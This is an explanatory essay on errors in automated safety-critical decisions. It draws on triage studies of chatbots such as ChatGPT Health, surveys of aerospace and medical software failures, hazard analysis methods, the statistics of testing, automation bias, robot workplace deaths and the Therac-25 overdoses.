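Adding test results and examination findings raised accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 per cent, mainly by reducing excess caution. Among patients who could stay at home, the share who got overcautious advice fell from 95.3 to 34.4 per cent. The extra findings did not help in emergencies. The miss rate there rose from 46.9 to 56.2 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance.

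A remark such as "my friend said it's nothing serious" affected the model's answers only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency. It raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent, though nearly all of them were still acceptable. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule out important differences between Black and white patients.

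The researchers also checked when ChatGPT displayed a banner with a link to a crisis line. In one scenario, a patient reported suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal test results. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14.

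### Same-day advice and a scale without "today"

Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this affected the result. They gave the 60 basic cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. When the models answered freely, two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted everyone's advice to letters. These were the results for the four emergency cases:

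| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 20.8% |

In the free-text answers to patients' messages, every answer counted as a missed emergency was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". The advice was typically to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a home blood test gave a bad result. The scale has no level between "24 to 48 hours" and "now", so reasonable advice could count as a missed emergency. The researchers could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

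They also questioned whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department, because a doctor who reviewed some of the answers thought he did not. If that doctor is right, most of the original 52 per cent reflects a disagreement between doctors. But one reviewer's opinion is weak evidence against the judgment of three physicians working from guidelines, and the disagreement does not explain the five misses in ketoacidosis.

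Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. Other researchers have tested still newer models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 missed emergencies. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, so a user could not have spotted the bad advice by asking how sure the chatbot was.

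OpenAI says that in its own tests GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, and that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in its answers than in answers written by other physicians. The company has since made Health in ChatGPT widely available, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

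People also disagree about triage, so a model cannot be expected to agree perfectly with a reference standard. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same triage level as physicians for 53.1 per cent of patients. ChatGPT 4o, an older model, matched the physicians for 76.1 per cent and Grok 3 for 47.0 per cent.

### People deciding with a model

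All these tests gave the model a complete description of the case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied what happens when ordinary people have to supply the description and act on the answer. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

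| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. On average, the three models named a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of the conversations, compared with 94.9 per cent when they received the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important facts. Even when a model named the right condition, many people did not include it in their final answer.

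Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do. A better exam score is therefore weak evidence that a newer model no longer has the problem.

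### The semantic gap

The designers of a triage service want it to send people to hospital when they need to go, without alarming everyone else. This aim is easy to state but very hard to specify for every patient. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify the *semantic gap*.

They give three causes. The first is that the world is too varied and changeable to describe in full. In triage, new diseases appear and patients describe the same pain in different ways. The second is that the system itself is complex and hard to predict. The third is that the machine takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgment, which people often cannot put into words. An experienced nurse, for example, may see that a patient looks ill before any measurement shows it.

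One example is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 measurements to sort patients into 750 states, ignoring how they got there. It then looks for actions likely to move the patient to a state with a higher score, whereas doctors want to cure the patient. Since it uses only what staff have entered in the electronic record, it might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

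Machine learning lets developers provide examples instead of specifying the behaviour in full. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the gap, because the developers then have to show that what the system learned matches what they intended. The same is true of the trained models that recognise pedestrians for driverless cars.

### Examples in place of requirements

Three things largely take the place of written requirements for a language model. The first is the training data. If physicians consistently give high scores to answers that send a certain kind of patient to hospital, the model will tend to give that advice, even though nobody has written the rule down. If the examples leave out a kind of patient, the specification has a gap, which is hard to notice because there is no document to read.

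Instructions are more like ordinary requirements because developers write them in plain language. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a front-line clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone should see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0 per cent, the highest accuracy in their study, though they ran this test only once. But an instruction only makes an answer more likely, and a model can fail to follow even a clear one.

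Test sets also give new models a standard to meet. OpenAI has physicians write realistic cases and detailed marking schemes, which it says "define what a strong response should do". That is very close to the definition of a requirement. However, a marking scheme applies only to the cases in the test, and it can be wrong or open to dispute, like the standard for the asthma patient.

### Requirements error or implementation error

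The missing document makes the three types of error harder to tell apart, because different errors can produce the same advice. Suppose the physicians who scored the training examples preferred calm advice for asthma patients who could still speak normally. ChatGPT Health would then have learned what it was taught, and the mistake would be a requirements error. If instead the examples clearly showed that these patients needed emergency care and the model failed to learn this, the mistake would be an implementation error.

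ChatGPT Health told the asthma patient to wait in 28 of 32 answers, which suggests that it had learned a consistent but possibly wrong standard. In the ketoacidosis case with blood results, it chose the emergency department 11 times and a wait of up to 48 hours five times. The medical facts were identical, and only details such as race, sex or a friend's remark differed. No sensible requirement would call for both answers, so this looks more like an implementation error. The problem with the crisis banner does too, if OpenAI meant the banner to appear whenever someone reports suicidal thoughts.

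These are guesses by outsiders. In the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one reviewer thought the missed emergencies probably reflected the make-up of the training data. Even if so, that would not settle whether the error lay in the requirements or the implementation, because training data serve partly as the requirement and partly as the material from which developers build the model.

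Execution errors are easier to recognise. One occurs when someone forgets to mention a stiff neck and the model works from incomplete input. Bean and colleagues found that more than half of the first messages they examined were incomplete, so designers should expect omissions. A service that does not ask about missing symptoms therefore has a requirements error as well.

### A limit on missed emergencies

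Developers cannot write a rule for every patient, but they can write requirements for the whole service. For example, they might require that, among people who need emergency care, the service tells no more than 1 per cent to wait. Testers can check this without knowing how the model works internally.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 1 per cent, a service would have to be tested on about 300 different emergencies and miss none (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). That is many more cases than the studies above used. Sixteen variants of one asthma patient do not count as 16 different emergencies.

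The service would also need a limit on false alarms, because it could avoid missing any emergencies by sending everybody to hospital. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have an emergency and the service wrongly sends 5 per cent of the others to hospital. That makes 495 unnecessary visits, about five for every emergency.

A single overall limit on missed emergencies could hide a dangerous weakness, as an average crash rate can. If severe asthma attacks made up 1 per cent of emergencies, the service could miss every one of them and still pass. Separate limits for the most dangerous conditions would prevent this. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tests triage tools separately on conditions that they must not miss, which is a step towards such limits.

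The tests should also let the model ask questions and measure what people decide to do, because much of the accuracy in Bean's study was lost at that stage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies in advance so every model gets the same information. For a few situations, developers can add written rules outside the model, such as always displaying the crisis banner when someone mentions suicidal thoughts.

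A written limit makes the types of error easier to separate again. A service that misses 5 per cent of emergencies when the limit is 1 per cent has an implementation error, whatever the cause inside the model. If it meets the limit and still leaves too many people without care, the limit is wrong. Doctors would still have to agree on what counts as an emergency, and the asthma case shows that they do not always do so.

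## Which errors are most common, and which checks find them

Surveys that sort many incidents by cause suggest that requirements errors are the largest group among serious failures, but probably not a majority. Requirements errors contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, the Qantas 72 upset and Uber's collision in Tempe, but people study these accidents because they were deadly or strange, so we can't use them to tell how common each type of error is.

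### What four surveys counted

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, such as those that run industrial machines. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition. HSE classified each incident's primary cause by the stage at which the mistake occurred. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* attributes 44 per cent of the incidents to inadequate specification, 20 per cent to changes after commissioning, 15 per cent to design and implementation, 15 per cent to operation and maintenance, and 6 per cent to installation and commissioning.

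*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines errors that engineers found late in the testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. On Voyager, 87 errors could have had significant or catastrophic effects, and on Galileo, 122 could have. For each one, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in working practices that had made that mistake likely.

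In about half of these errors (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo), the software had a function but performed it incorrectly. The main human mistake behind them was a failure to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the errors with that cause, the requirement was missing. Where the fault lay in the connection between the software and another part of the spacecraft, the usual cause was poor communication between teams.

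Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* is the largest recent survey of aerospace software errors. Her team at NASA collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in spaceflight. The team judged that extra code could have prevented 40 per cent of them. It traced 58 per cent of the incidents to the program's logic, 16 per cent to stored data, 15 per cent to sensor readings and 11 per cent to commands from operators. Only 18 per cent were programming mistakes in the traditional sense.

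The FDA reviewed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. According to its guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), 192 of those 242 (79 per cent) involved defects that developers had introduced when they changed software already in use. The insulin app and NATS's flight plan software fit this pattern. However, the FDA's figure does not separate wrong requirements from wrong code.

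### How incidents get into a survey

HSE wanted to raise awareness, so it used case studies of obvious, preventable defects. A missing line in a specification makes a good lesson, which may be one reason such omissions appear so often. The sample of 34 incidents is also small. Even if HSE had picked them at random, a share of 44 per cent would be consistent with a true figure between about 27 and 62 per cent.

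Prokop included incidents in which, in hindsight, the software could or should have been written differently. As she acknowledges, it is usually easy after an accident to think of a few lines of code that would have prevented it. Her results also changed when the list of incidents changed. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) found missing code in 30 per cent of 47 incidents, or about 14. The later count found it in 22 of 55, or 40 per cent. If the later list kept all 47 earlier incidents, then either all eight new ones involved missing code or the team changed some of its earlier answers.

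Testing also affects the figures, because it removes some kinds of error more effectively than others. As an invented example, suppose developers make 300 implementation errors and 100 requirements errors. Testing against the requirements removes 90 per cent of the implementation errors but only 20 per cent of the requirements errors. The finished system then contains 30 implementation errors and 80 requirements errors, so requirements errors make up 73 per cent of what remains. Requirements errors could therefore account for most accidents even when developers make more implementation errors.

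Lutz's sample is less affected by this because she studied errors that engineers caught before the system went into use. But they caught them late, after earlier tests had presumably removed many simple coding mistakes.

All four surveys probably miss requirements errors that do harm without a visible failure. The American hospital program that predicted cost instead of illness never crashed, set off an alarm or caused a recall, so a survey of incidents would not include it. Such errors are therefore likely to be more common than the surveys suggest.

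### One accident, several possible labels

The share of each error type also depends on what the person classifying an incident records. Prokop listed the 737 MAX crashes under sensor input, because a false reading activated MCAS, and also under missing code. Seven of the eight incidents in her table that she traced to sensors have both labels. In these cases an execution error triggered the failure and the software lacked the code to prevent it, so a survey that recorded only the trigger would miss most of the requirements errors.

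Some of her answers are debatable. She counts the MAX among the 16 per cent of incidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but a single faulty sensor is an ordinary failure, and Boeing had no studies to support its four-second assumption about pilots. The description fits Qantas 72 better, since the investigators doubted that anyone would have tested two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. For the radiation overdoses in Panama, she answered no to the question about missing code, although a few lines rejecting double loops would have prevented them.

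Lutz's method has a similar difficulty. If a programmer misunderstands a clear requirement, Lutz's second question traces the fault to the requirements, even though the requirement was sound and the fault is an implementation error. Only the cases where nobody had written the requirement are clearly requirements errors.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the common claim. In HSE's survey, specification was the largest single cause by a wide margin, and Prokop found missing code more than twice as often as traditional programming mistakes. But both shares are below half and depend heavily on judgment. These surveys don't justify neglecting code reviews, because those reviews may be why the share of coding errors is low.

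### What proof and testing can find

A formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program meets a requirement for every possible input, while a test tries only some inputs. Both can find implementation errors, but no form of verification can find a wrong requirement. A proof that the A330's algorithm used a new angle-of-attack value after 1.2 seconds would have succeeded, because Airbus had specified this behaviour.

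A proof can still help if engineers use it to check a broader requirement. Airbus believed that no single unit could make the A330 pitch down, and an attempt to prove this would have failed at the second spike. Such a proof is practical for one small algorithm with three inputs, but much harder for a model that recognises pedestrians, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Realistic trials can also reveal what the requirements leave out. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment crossed the International Date Line, and their navigation and communication computers crashed. Prokop asks whether the requirements should have covered the date line, or whether a test that imitated the real flight would have been a better way to find the problem. She recommends such tests, along with tests that use random and abnormal inputs. These tests work as validation if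 the testers look for any bad outcome instead of just checking that each requirement is met.

Stored data need their own check, because people may change them for each flight while the code stays the same. In 1999, a missing decimal point in a data file sent a Titan rocket out of control, and the US lost the Milstar satellite it was carrying. Testing with the previous flight's data would not have found the error. Prokop recommends that experts review such data before every flight.

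To find execution errors, engineers can feed in bad data on purpose or monitor the system while it runs. The simplest monitor is a watchdog timer, which detects when a computer stops responding. But in 85 per cent of Prokop's incidents, the software kept running and produced something wrong, which a watchdog would have missed. Restarting the computer would have helped in only four of the 55 incidents. A useful monitor has to check whether the output makes sense, so someone has to specify what sensible output looks like.

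### A robot at a blind corner

Hazard analysis starts from possible harm and works back to the decisions that could cause it. It can find requirements errors because it does not depend on the requirements being correct. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) applies Decision Safety Analysis, a method made for automated decisions, to small robots that deliver packages in a university building.

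The analysts first list the features of the surroundings that matter to a decision, then the options open to the machine. They combine each option with what is true and what the machine believes. After working out the result of each combination, they write requirements to prevent the dangerous ones. Suppose a robot is carrying a package along a corridor with an object in its path, and there may be a blind corner ahead:

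| Is there a blind corner? | Does the robot believe there is? | Continue at the same speed | Continue more slowly | Take another route | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Correct | Safe but inefficient |
| Yes | No | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, despite a wrong belief | Safe but inefficient |
| No | Yes | Safe, but a planning fault | Safe, but a planning fault | Safe, but a planning fault | Possibly unsafe because sudden |
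| No | No | Correct | Safe, but a planning fault | Not listed | Not listed |

When the robot has information about a blind corner, the danger comes from a bad decision. Osborne et al. therefore require it to consider such corners when it plans a route, slow down to 0.25 metres per second and warn people with sound and light.

None of these rules helps if the robot hasn't identified the corner, so the analysis produced two more requirements. The building's management system has to enforce a low speed near permanent blind corners, whether or not the robot has identified them. The robot also has to detect temporary ones, such as when a bag left beside a desk blocks its view. It might do this by checking whether its depth camera can see as far as usual.

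Cruise's software also applied a sound rule to a situation it had misidentified when the car pulled over with a woman underneath. A table like this one for "collision" would have included a person under the car, the software mistaking the collision for a side impact, and "pull over" as a possible response. The danger of dragging the person would then have been hard to overlook.

Some of the robot's requirements need more work. The table still lists "Continue more slowly" as hazardous, so somebody has to show that 0.25 metres per second is slow enough. If the robot normally moved at 1 metre per second, slowing to 0.25 would reduce its energy in a collision to a sixteenth, which may or may not be enough to protect a child. Another requirement is that the robot must not falsely detect blind corners. No real sensor can meet this requirement, so testers would need a maximum rate of false detections.

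The full analysis gave 32 safety requirements. For comparison, the team also applied an established method that tries guide words, such as "no" or "more", at every logical step. This produced 834 lines of analysis but no further requirements for the robots. The result is encouraging, but the inventors of the new method made the comparison themselves, on one system in a controllable building.

Decision Safety Analysis also depends on the list of features in its first step. If nobody lists people crossing away from crosswalks, no row of the table will include them. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge this and leave completing the list to other research. Because their table treats a belief as either true or false, it would probably not have revealed that the timing of a second spike mattered on the A330.

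### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, deals with timing more directly. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. They consider four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller fails to give it; gives it when it is harmful; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

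For MCAS, the command is to lower the nose. One unsafe case is lowering the nose when the real angle of attack is normal. The analyst would look for reasons the computer might do this, and a false sensor reading is an obvious candidate. The analyst would then see that the computer had no second reading to compare it with. By considering a command that continues too long, the analyst would also find the repeated movements, which no limit on a single movement could control.

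The right answer is easy to reach in hindsight, but the method would still have made one of Boeing's shortcuts harder to take. Boeing did not separately analyse a single sensor giving wrong readings because it had already rated a worse combination of sensor failures. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn against screening out risks like this too early. They want analysts to search harder for situations in which several factors combine, even if each looks manageable alone.

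### What the York guidance requires

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), includes the analysis of decisions in a longer process of eight stages and 31 activities. Developers who follow this process produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

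Under SACE, developers first describe the environment in which the system will operate, identify the hazardous scenarios that its decisions could create, and define what safe operation means in those scenarios. They then derive detailed safety requirements and a design. They validate their work at each step before the design, so they look for requirements errors long before anyone tests the finished system against its requirements.

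A separate stage covers operation outside the expected surroundings. The system has to recognise that it has reached their limits, handle the transition and follow a strategy that keeps the risk low. Waymo's cars needed something like this for flooded roads.

Version 1.1 of SACE, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the last stage, on verification. Its scope is much the same as in 2022. It assumes that somebody has already decided how safe the system must be. It covers a single system rather than several working together, and it refers developers to separate guidance for machine-learning components. Its activities end when the system goes into service, but the FDA's recall figures and Waymo's August 2025 release suggest that developers should repeat much of the analysis whenever they change the software.

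### How much a clean test record proves

If a system has a chance *p* of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free trials that a system with that rate would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

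It explains why a triage service would need about 300 test emergencies, and it applies equally to hours of operation:

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without a failure | Time for one computer running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

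Aviation uses the figure in the last row. In a table of event frequencies for American airspace that Feary and Roth reproduce, an "extremely improbable" event has a probability below one in a billion per operation or hour. Testing cannot establish such a low rate before an aircraft enters service, because it would take 342 years even with a thousand computers tested at once.

Long experience in service doesn't fully solve the problem either. Qantas 72 was the only upset of its kind in about 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. European guidance allowed 10. But after one failure, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, which gives 17 upsets per 100 million hours. Even 28 million hours were therefore too few to show with 95 per cent confidence that the aircraft met the standard.

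The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same, and both assumptions are easy to violate. A million miles on dry roads provide no evidence about driving through floods. The second assumption failed for NATS's flight plan software, which changed.

A clean test record covers all three types of error if the testers count any harmful outcome as a failure, though only at the rate shown in the table. If they count only departures from the written requirements, the record provides no evidence about requirements errors.

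### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so engineers calculate such rates by multiplying the failure rates of separate computers. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. A rate of one in 100,000 hours is practical to test, because it takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months with a hundred computers.

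Voting among channels and identical backups both depend on failures being independent, and identical programs don't fail independently. Separately written programs should do better, and in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested how much better. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together. Each program had to decide whether radar data justified launching an interceptor against a missile.

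Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and sometimes as many as eight did. Independent failures would have coincided far less often.

In a 1990 follow-up that Prokop quotes, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the mistakes and concluded that using different programming languages would not have reduced the faults much. This is probably because some inputs are difficult for everybody. If a specification includes an awkward special case, several capable programmers may get it wrong in any language.

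The programmers were students, and they all solved the same problem, so an industrial team might have fewer coinciding failures. Separately written programs can still help even when some failures coincide. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and a tenth of those failures coincide. Both then fail together on one input in 10,000. That is a tenth of the failure rate of one program alone, but a hundred times the one in a million expected if the failures were independent.

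Separate programs also can't correct a mistake in the requirements they share, as on Qantas 72. Prokop argues that developers who pay for a second program should base it on different requirements and test it separately. None of her 55 incidents came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system, so varying those would have prevented none of them. With two sets of requirements, though, the programs may disagree even when both are behaving acceptably.

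### People as monitors

The most common backup for an automated decision is a person. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this often works less well than expected. Designers automate a task partly because they think people are unreliable, but then rely on people to monitor the machine and do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.

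Bainbridge pointed out that even a motivated person can't keep paying attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Skills fade too, so an operator who rarely does the task by hand will be out of practice when the machine fails, which is also when the task is likely to be unusually hard. If designers chose a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

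Uber's operator is an extreme example of fading attention, but monitoring can fail even when people are paying attention. On 25 February 2009, the crew of a Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam knew that the left radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. According to Feary and Roth, they did not realise how its false readings would affect the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power. The display used the same message for two autothrottle modes, one of which the crew expected. The engines produced too little thrust, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

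People may also accept a machine's advice in place of their own judgment, a tendency called *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

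The radiologists knew they were in a study and may be more careful with real patients. But their accuracy fell so much when the suggestion was wrong that it would be unwise to count a doctor's approval as an independent check. Experience helped, but even the experts gave wrong answers to more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

However, people can sometimes rescue a failing system because they are not bound by a specification. Feary and Roth object to treating them as the weak link. After the 2011 tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, operators ran instruments from car batteries, which was not in any procedure. Prokop's survey describes how the crew of Apollo 10 regained control by hand after a wrong switch setting sent their spacecraft tumbling. Both groups could see that something was badly wrong and had some way to act, whereas the physicists in Panama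 had no visible failure and no second number to compare with the program's.

Designers can get a second answer to compare with the machine's by asking the person to answer first. A radiologist would record an assessment before seeing the machine's suggestion, and a physicist would calculate the beam time before opening the program. The two answers are then much closer to independent, and a disagreement can reveal an implementation error, an execution error or sometimes a bad requirement. But the person has to do the whole task, so automation saves much less work. A hospital could limit the extra work by asking for a separate answer only in the most dangerous cases and in a random sample of the others.

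## How these hazards differ from those of machines that do physical work

A fence protects the people outside it from whatever a welding robot does, and cutting the power makes it safe to go in. Such simple safeguards rarely work against a bad automated decision, and checking the decision often means working out the answer a second time. The makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine replaced some physical safeguards with software, and between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses.

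### How robots kill people

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted deaths for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). He searched a national register of fatal injuries at work for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the descriptions to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, about 1.6 a year. The categories below overlap.

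| Circumstance | Deaths out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Robot fixed in one place | 34 |
| Workplace in manufacturing | 32 |
| Robot touched the person while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Running machinery caught or crushed the person | 25 |
| Somebody was doing maintenance on the robot | 24 |

In 12 of the 17 maintenance cases that include details of the work, somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case that safety investigators examined, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. In the first known American death, at a car plant in 1979, a robot arm struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes.

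A robot can kill somebody without breaking down. In the cases that investigators examined, the robot still had power and nobody had locked it out (switched it off and secured the switch so that it couldn't start again). A fence gives little protection in such cases because the worker has a reason to be inside it.

The true number of deaths is probably higher, because the register has no separate code for robots and Layne thinks his keyword search missed some cases. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a robot, since no definition is generally accepted.

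Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, although worldwide installations are only a rough guide to the number of robots in America.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. All but 14 happened in manufacturing, which uses 89 per cent of the country's industrial robots.

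### Fences, interlocks and limits on force

ISO's *Safety of machinery* describes ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machines. Designers first try to remove a hazard, for example by using a weaker motor. They then put guards around any remaining danger, and finally warn users about anything the guards don't cover.

The current edition dates from 2010. The revision adds sections on cybersecurity and protection against corruption, according to *Safety of machinery* (2025), a notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. The public could comment on the latest draft, listed in DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), until 14 September 2026.

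Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. The third edition of its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers emergency stops, unexpected start-up, speed limits, and the time and distance a robot needs to stop. It also covers interlocks, which let a machine run only if some condition holds. For example, a switch on a gate can cut a robot's power whenever the gate opens.

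Some robots work without a fence, and the standard includes two ways of protecting the people beside them. The first is to monitor the distance between the person and the robot. Suppose somebody walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, and the system needs half a second to detect them and stop the arm. The gap can shrink by 1.3 metres in that time ((1.6 + 1) × 0.5), so the system must start responding while the gap is still larger than that. Unlike a driverless car, the system doesn't have to predict what the person intends to do.

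The second method is to limit the robot's power and force so that a collision does little harm. The new edition divides robots into two classes. According to IDEC, which sells safety equipment, Class I robots are slower and weaker, while Class II robots, the majority, have to meet stricter requirements. The main changes listed by ANSI, the American standards institute, include a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert.

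The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". According to IDEC, the standard now refers to collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a protected space. This makes sense because an arm that is safe when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife.

### Robots and automated decisions compared

| | Machine doing physical work | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
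| How harm reaches people | Directly, by crushing, striking or trapping | Usually through something else that acts on the decision, such as an aircraft's tail, a radiation beam or a nurse |
| Who is exposed, and where | Mostly workers within reach | Passengers, patients and the public, often far from the computer |
| Wear or design | Parts wear out, and designs can be wrong | Software doesn't wear out, so faults come from its design, its data or the hardware that runs it |
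| Whether people can see the failure | Usually | Often not, because a wrong answer can look ordinary |
| How many copies share it | One for a worn part, all for a design fault | Usually every copy with the same software |
| Whether a guard helps | Yes, if it keeps people away or limits force | Only if somebody can say which answers are unacceptable |
| Whether a spare helps | Yes, against worn parts | Not if it has the same fault or receives the same bad input |
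| How fast people can stop it | Often within a second or so of noticing | From seconds to years, mostly depending on when somebody notices |

The row on wear simplifies the difference, because machines that do physical work also have hazards that wear does not cause. If workers clear jams with the power on because the proper shutdown takes too long, that is a systematic failure in IEC 61508's terms, and a spare robot would be just as dangerous.

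Stopping a machine also takes much less time than discovering that it needs stopping. The physicists in Panama could have stopped using their planning program in a minute, but took seven months to find out it was wrong.

NIOSH's count has no equivalent for automated decisions, because no register records patients who became sicker after a computer ranked them too low.

### The Therac-25 without its hardware guards

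*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the overdoses using lawsuits and government records. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 and installed 11 of them, five in the US and six in Canada. The machine could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a metal target.

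A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. For X-ray treatment, the turntable put the target in place with a filter that evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A third position, used with no beam, held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient. Firing the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position could therefore be deadly.

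The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the machine. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine.

AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It noted correctly that software doesn't wear out. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying either number. The company later cited 2,700 hours of testing, which its quality manager clarified meant hours of use. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the rule of three would rule out only failure rates above about one per 900 hours.

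| Date | Place | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient |
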